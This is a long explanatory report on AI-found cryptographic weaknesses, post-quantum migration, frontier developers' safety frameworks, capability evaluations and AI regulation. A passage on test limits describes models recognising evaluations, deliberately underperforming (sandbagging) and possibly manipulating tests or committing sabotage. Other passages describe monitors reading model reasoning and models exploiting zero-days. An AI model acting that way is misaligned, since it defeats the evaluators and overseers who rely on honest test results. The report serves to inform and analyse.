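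Signatures are different, because forging one in 2040 doesn't reveal an old conversation. For them x is usually zero, and the test is whether y exceeds z. But y can be very long. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, quotes security specialist Ryan Hurst's warning that equipment bought today may still be running in twenty years. If nobody can update it, an attacker who learns to forge signatures could install malicious software on it for as long as it stays in use.

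The inequality leaves out cost and assumes that z is known. The decision rule can account for both cost and uncertainty about z if p is the probability that the break comes before year x + y and that someone has recorded the data. In 2024 the White House estimated that migrating federal systems, apart from national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. That would be worthwhile for a possible loss of $71 billion if p were above 10 percent. If the possible loss were $710 billion, p would only need to be above 1 percent.

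### Twelve years to retire SHA-1

The retirement of an older algorithm, SHA-1, shows how long migration can take. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a 160-bit fingerprint. Computers sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file. An attacker who could make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision) could therefore get a harmless one signed and then substitute the other.

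Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed fewer than 2^69, about 2,000 times faster but still too slow for anyone to demonstrate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards for the US government, acted on this theoretical result. In 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures after 2010, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

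The rest of the internet took longer to abandon SHA-1. Google's Chrome browser began rejecting websites that relied on it in January 2017. A month later, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first collision, two different PDF files with the same fingerprint, after about 2^63 computations. Twelve years of warning had been barely enough, and perhaps too little, since an intelligence agency could have found a collision earlier without disclosing it. NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to end their remaining uses of SHA-1.

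Delay in replacing MD5, an older hash function, left Microsoft open to attack. Researchers published collisions for MD5 in 2004, but one of Microsoft's systems still relied on it years later. In 2012 investigators discovered that the makers of Flame, a spying program, had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature.

### The post-quantum timetable

In 2005 the NSA urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which need smaller keys. Ten years later, as Bellovin recounts on SMBlog, it advised those who had not yet moved to save their money for methods that could resist a quantum computer. Ordinary computers can run these "post-quantum" methods. No standards for them existed, so NIST ran a public selection process and issued the first three in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. NIST has also chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics,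 as a backup for ML-KEM.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on the migration in June 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it gives agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier dates for their most important systems. (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, instead describes the order as moving the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030.) OODA Loop's *NSA sets 2035 post quantum cryptography deadline* gives the NSA's earlier targets for different kinds of equipment. Together with a draft plan that NIST published in November 2024, these produce the following timetable:

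| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use post-quantum methods |
| 2030 | Important federal systems use them to agree on keys; network equipment for national security adopts them; NIST discourages 2,048-bit RSA |
| 2031 | Important federal systems use them for signatures |
| 2033 | Browsers, servers and cloud services for national security use only the new methods |
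| 2035 | Federal migration ends; NIST forbids RSA and elliptic curves |

NIST also advises organisations to develop "crypto agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without losing security or interrupting operations. An organisation with this ability will need less time for any future migration, including one away from a post-quantum standard that turns out to be weak. It can therefore prepare before anyone knows which algorithm will fail.

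### The lattice results

At the end of 2026, two sets of AI discoveries added to the worry about quantum computers, and many people confused them. The first concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Without secret information, it is extremely hard for an attacker who sees a point slightly off the grid to work out which grid point it came from. The standards use structured lattices, whose patterns make them efficient but might also help an attacker.

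Anthropic sent drafts of its quantum research results to the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November, and published the results on 30 November. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company produced them with unreleased Claude models. After days of rumours that a laboratory had broken common encryption, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such findings.

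CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main result is a quantum algorithm with a running time of roughly n^(poly(k) × log n), where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and poly(k) is a quantity that increases with k. The running time of earlier attacks grew about exponentially with n. Leaving k aside, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise an exponential running time from 2^256 to 2^512, but would raise a running time of n^(log n) only from 2^64 to 2^81. The new algorithm is therefore much faster if n is big enough.

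In the real standards, n is fixed at 256, and the stronger versions add components instead of increasing n. The other terms in the formula also make the attack require an enormous amount of computation. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. Previously known attacks are much faster but still impractical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may be safer. It said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

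CIRG recommended continuing the migration because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort. It expected the lattice attack to improve, and asked for more standards based on different mathematics. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. The evidence did not justify more than these modest measures. Wang's 2005 attack on SHA-1 was already faster than any other, whereas the lattice attack is slower in practice than the attacks it was meant to improve on.

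### The warnings of 2 December

Two days later the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three agencies judged that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call for a faster migration.

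The agencies did not name the affected algorithms, so outside experts looked for clues in the NSA's technical advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections, were probably broken or much weaker than expected. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, had several reasons:

- The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, and for a signature method that usually relies on a 256-bit curve.
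- It did not ask them to look for RSA, and it accepted 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as stopgaps.
- It described the discoveries as a threat in addition to quantum computers, which suggests an attack that ordinary computers could run.
- It accepted a common hybrid method that its earlier guidance had ruled out, apparently because speed now mattered more.

Larger elliptic curves could plausibly remain secure against a new attack that threatens smaller ones. The best published attack takes about 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve and 2^192 on a 384-bit curve. If a new method cut both exponents by a quarter, breaking the smaller curve would take 2^96 steps, which the richest attackers might eventually manage, but breaking the larger one would take 2^144, which they could not. Cryptographers might call the smaller curve "broken" even if no one could carry out the attack, because they can use the word for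 any curve that can be attacked substantially faster than it should be.

But the NSA's list is ambiguous evidence. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so omitting an algorithm does not imply that it is insecure. Matishak and Martin note that the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove were already unapproved for national security systems. Bellovin, like Valsorda, inferred that some elliptic curves had become too weak, but both were reading the same document, so their agreement adds little evidence.

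### A week of partial explanations

The warnings caused alarm well beyond the systems they were meant for. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. According to Shostack, Prince then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidance. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the migration a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Bitcoin, which depends on a 256-bit elliptic curve, lost more than 20 percent of its value (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

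In a short statement on 3 December, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised earlier retirement dates for RSA and elliptic curves, but gave no technical details. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request.

On 5 December the two companies responded with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that did not mention a pause. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they would move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027 instead of several years later.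 They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

The public record on the two sets of findings is therefore very uneven:

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | Two new post-quantum standards | Unnamed algorithms in use today |
| Public evidence | Full papers | Statements by governments and companies |
| Outside opinion | CIRG found no practical threat | The UK's cyber security agency called the discovery valid |
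| What experts infer | The attack will probably improve | It concerns 256-bit curves and needs no quantum computer |
| What remains secret | Whether any further attempts succeeded | The algorithms, the method and the cost of an attack |

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has disclosed whether the findings break the affected methods completely or only weaken the assumptions behind them. That is the most important missing fact for an operator deciding how quickly to act.

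### The proposed limits on research

On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much wider restrictions (republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Two anonymous sources said people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. They said the NSA might also require a first look at significant code-breaking results and limit what commercial AI users could do to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

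According to the same sources, Google had also paused its research at the NSA's request. Google had largely stopped in November, and Anthropic had largely stopped in October. The last comparable American effort was in the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually gave up.

### How much secrecy helps

Soghoian, an independent security expert, objects that the warnings were too vague to act on safely. He fears a rushed upgrade that takes important systems down and costs far more than a planned one. The agencies could reply that naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and that everyone needs to move to the same new standards anyway. This is a good defence of the general advice, because the migration protects users whichever old method is weak. It was also already under way, so the agencies needed only enough evidence to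 justify speeding it up.

It is a weaker defence of the vagueness, because a company with RSA in one system and a 256-bit curve in another cannot tell which to replace first. And if Valsorda's inference is right, skilled attackers can already work out where to look from the NSA's own list, while ordinary users are left confused. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts think businesses should move quickly even though there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but recommended a "measured approach" for most others. His advice fits Mosca's inequality better than a single message for everyone, because x differs so much between organisations.

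Soghoian also objects that outsiders have to take the claims on trust. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and Soghoian says it may already have known of the weaknesses and kept them secret. There is no public evidence that it did. He doubts that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for software flaws covers weaknesses in mathematics.

Some evidence supports the government's account. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technical officer, saying the discovery is new and valid. But the NSA had briefed the centre, so he may not be an independent source. The companies' decision to hurry their migration is more persuasive because it costs them money, but it doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are.

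CIRG's work on the lattice results suggests a compromise. Its members had two weeks with the results before publication, and gave the public an estimate of the danger and their reasons for it. A similar group could examine the undisclosed weaknesses and publish which algorithms they affect and roughly what resources an attack would need, without describing the method. That would still help attackers somewhat, but much less than publishing the full papers would.

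The restrictions on research are harder to defend. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results, because code-breaking is a major national security issue. A stolen attack could do great damage, as the NSA's EternalBlue tool did after it was stolen. But Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune on 4 December that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She favoured careful disclosure instead.

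The timing supports Goldwasser. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, so other laboratories could probably do the same. Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. A rival with an equally capable model would still have to choose the right problem and use enough computing power on it. Even so, a lead of about three months is shorter than the fastest announced migration, which runs until mid-2027.

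It is therefore reasonable to keep a working attack secret while users migrate, but much less reasonable to stop looking for other attacks. CIRG had asked the laboratories to share which systems they tried to break, how hard they tried and which ones they couldn't break. Those failed attempts are some of the best available evidence that the replacements are sound. If the pause also covers the post-quantum standards, researchers may not find a flaw in them until after everyone has switched.

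## How AI developers act on demonstrations of dangerous ability

Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to publish their methods for attacking encryption. They also decide for themselves whether each new AI model is safe to release. Nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack with a model's help, so developers rely on capability demonstrations, which are test results showing that a model can perform a dangerous task or help a person do so. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards (quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*).

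### How a safety framework works

Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability, ideally before any model has reached them. Each developer tests its models as they improve. If a model may have reached a threshold, the developer adds the safeguards listed for that threshold or holds the model back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared 12 such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight included conditions for halting development, and seven covered elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to bring out a model's best performance.

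Developers need time to build safeguards, so tests have to give a warning before a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in the scale of training. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques.

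Engineers in other fields often use risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size, as civil aviation does for catastrophic failures. To apply such a limit to an AI model, a developer would have to know how many people want to commit an attack, how many of them would use the model, how much it would help them and how often the safeguards would stop them. Suppose a model without safeguards raises each attacker's yearly chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The model adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a successful attack if 100 people are trying and 0.05 percentage points if five are, but a test of the model would give the same result in both cases.

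Developers mostly use capability thresholds because ability is the part of the risk they can measure. A capability threshold is a surrogate measure, like the QT interval for drugs. Developers can use it to decide when to act without committing to a particular level of risk.

### The wording now in force

The three leading developers' frameworks cover several dangers, but their thresholds for biological weapons are the easiest to compare. The sources are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The Google DeepMind threshold in the table uses the wording of the September 2025 version.

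| Developer | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Safeguards at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard |
| OpenAI ("High") | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create known biological or chemical threats | No deployment until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
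| Google DeepMind | The model helps actors with low to medium resources, causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Internal approval of a safety argument before general release |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm depends on probability as well as ability. But the company doesn't say how much additional harm is too much. OpenAI doesn't give a number for "sufficiently minimized" either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

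OpenAI compares each model with a fixed baseline of 2021, which keeps small increases in risk from going unnoticed as they add up. If each model made an attacker 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the model before it, no single release would look alarming, but after five releases the attacker would be 7.6 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic similarly uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

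In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applied that threshold to models that could "significantly help" a capable team. Under the wording used since May, a model must be able to replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, which is a harder test to meet. But the feared catastrophe now only has to be comparable to Covid-19 or worse, rather than "far beyond" it, which is easier to meet. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the company wrote in its own update log that it "revises" the threshold.

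Developers have also made their promises more conditional. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

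This argument resembles the EPA's argument that regulating vehicle emissions is futile. It is somewhat persuasive when several companies have equally capable models, but much less so when one is ahead. Every company can also use it to excuse the others.

Google DeepMind made its Frontier Safety Framework more sensitive in April 2026 by adding "tracked capability levels" in some domains, alongside the critical levels that trigger its strictest measures. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes this as an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

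### Claude Opus 4: acting because a test could not exclude danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could use its ordinary safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. To use them, Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was safe.

Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model than with the tools they already have. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's published safety assessment of the model, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group could use only basic internet resources. The others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed list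 of the necessary steps.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 |

Uplift is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's measured uplift was below 2.8, but the trial was too imprecise to confirm that its true uplift was. At the edges of the stated margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Both averages are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions, but even a control score of 20 percent, with the other average unchanged, would have put the uplift above 3.

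A drug with a result this imprecise would fail a QT study. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. It said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen requests and answers about weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4, and most customers would never ask for anything the classifiers blocked, so the safeguards disrupted little enough to be justified on inconclusive evidence. Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders, which it described as a minor revision.

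### ChatGPT Agent and Astra: the same rule at OpenAI

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published in June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the High level. A month later it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High and activated the safeguards for that level, calling this a precautionary approach.

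If this was a false alarm, it did little damage, because OpenAI had already prepared the safeguards and still released the product. Nobody can say whether it was a false alarm, since a lack of attacks could also mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried.

In August 2026, OpenAI used the same reasoning to justify a more disruptive measure. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The High level requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the model's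 test environments and had monitors read its written reasoning for signs of dangerous actions. It acted on preliminary results, the morning after reaching its conclusion about Astra.

### Claude Mythos Preview: holding back a model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

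This was stronger evidence than the biological trial, because finding an exploitable flaw in real software is the dangerous task itself rather than a stand-in for it, and the software's maker can confirm the flaw by running the exploit. But when Anthropic made the announcement, makers had repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, so Anthropic could safely describe only a few of them, and the public had to take most of the evidence on trust.

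Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction. It has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but none for hacking. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to take measures the policy does not require, such as pausing development. Anthropic therefore relied on its own judgement in imposing the most prominent restriction of a model so far.

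Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Limiting access cost Anthropic sales and excluded smaller organisations that could have used the model to check their own systems. The programme's benefit depended on how long rivals needed to catch up and how quickly participants could make repairs.

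The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, independently tested Mythos Preview. The model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

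The simulated network had no security staff watching for intruders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks if somebody gave it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Epoch's estimate supports restricting Mythos for a time, but it also implies that the restriction would help for only months. Rivals on the old trend would reach the same level of exploitation around November.

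Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had judged that it could now sell the model for most uses without allowing the dangerous ones, though it had not found the ability harmless. The safeguards were less restrictive than withholding the model, but the question was now whether users could get around them, rather than what the model could do.

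### What the tests can and cannot show

A model that completes a dangerous task under realistic conditions has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought there was only a small risk that the evaluations had seriously underestimated the model's ability.

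Test results can depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time will fail a single test 19 times out of 20, but given 20 independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily check each result, as a hacker often can, but someone growing a pathogen may not get 20 chances. Good elicitation also takes time. Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six partly because rushed testing gave poorer results.

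Many tests measure a proxy for the dangerous task. The Opus 4 trial scored written plans, and nobody tried to make a weapon. Such a test can overstate the danger, because someone who writes a good plan may still lack the manual skill to grow a pathogen. OpenAI also noted in June 2025 that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. The test can also understate the danger, because a two-day writing exercise cannot measure how much a model would help someone through months of failed experiments.

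A newer difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. It might refuse a dangerous request that it would otherwise carry out, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives no guarantee that Anthropic can keep showing that its models won't commit sabotage, because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. Extra attempts and better prompts cannot fix this, because a model that hides an ability may do so every time.

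Even without sandbagging, it was becoming harder to show that models lacked an ability. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### A threshold that outsiders could check

That threshold later gave outsiders a rare chance to examine a developer's judgement. It addresses the concern that AI could speed up AI development until other dangerous abilities appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. Under the current policy, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in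 one. For example, if the combined effect of more computing power and better methods used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold.

In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version it gave METR, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

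METR published its own measurements on the same day, 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them. On Anthropic's index of model performance, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

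Five days later, Anthropic declared in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The company had already warned in an earlier filing that this might happen soon, so METR's report may not have changed its mind.

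Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The planned measures include research into stronger security, complete records of how the company develops its models, and outside review of its risk reports. A measurement this uncertain could hardly justify a long halt by itself, but it does justify better records and more review, which would also make the next measurement more reliable.

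### Embedded evaluators

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to that of its employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can redact information in narrow categories, such as customers' data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

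OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September, before the terms were public, that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges contends that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas METR's access depends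 on Anthropic's consent.

METR's November assessment supports part of this criticism. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. The team took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, a broader right than the October terms describe. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about this, the company refused to supply the full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

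METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed the threshold, and disclosed how much evidence was missing. Without METR's access, outsiders would not have known that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. METR is therefore a useful source of information about Anthropic, even though it cannot stop a release.

### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. Sceptics see a commercial motive in such warnings, or an attempt to win regulation that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company's warnings and its support for regulation have led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

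The sceptics gained some support in late November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have seen the delay as a sign of strength or welcomed the caution itself. Either way, the restraint did not obviously cost shareholders anything.

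*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) responds to the charge of marketing by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check how much. A better reply is that whether an exploit works does not depend on who profits from announcing it. The UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell Claude, confirmed that Mythos Preview was a substantial advance. Epoch AI accepted the claim about exploiting flaws but did not fully accept the one about finding them. The charge is harder to answer when the developer withholds the evidence, as Anthropic did at first with most of the flaws.

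Developers can also have a motive to understate danger, because crossing a threshold brings costly obligations and awkward questions. In August, Anthropic gave the public the less alarming version of its estimate.

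## How governments have regulated frontier AI before and after its first incidents

Until July 2026, governments that wanted to regulate frontier AI had to rely on test results, theory and expert opinion, because there had been no major incident. On that basis, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broad safety bill, in August 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to turn off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety.

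Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, writing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he agreed, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He was therefore asking for evidence short of an incident, and he did not specify how much would be enough. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that the bill had an empirical basis and that the developers themselves acknowledged real and rapidly growing risks.

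### The dispute over evidence

Some opponents of early regulation argue that nobody can estimate the risk. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that there is no past data for calibrating predictions of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI. The same year, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, took a milder position, calling for a high standard of evidence for policies that require a major commitment from government. They also wanted more research on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it.

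Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to restrict one model. Suppose attackers have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss with existing tools, and a 1.1 percent chance with a new model. Restricting the model would reduce the expected loss by $10 million a year. A regulator who attributed the whole 1.1 percent to the model would overstate the benefit elevenfold. However, if the baseline includes rivals' latest models, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

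In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues that governments have long acted on risks they could only estimate roughly, such as pandemics. If a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he favours a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. He also thinks experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, such as AI surpassing people and its goals conflicting with theirs.

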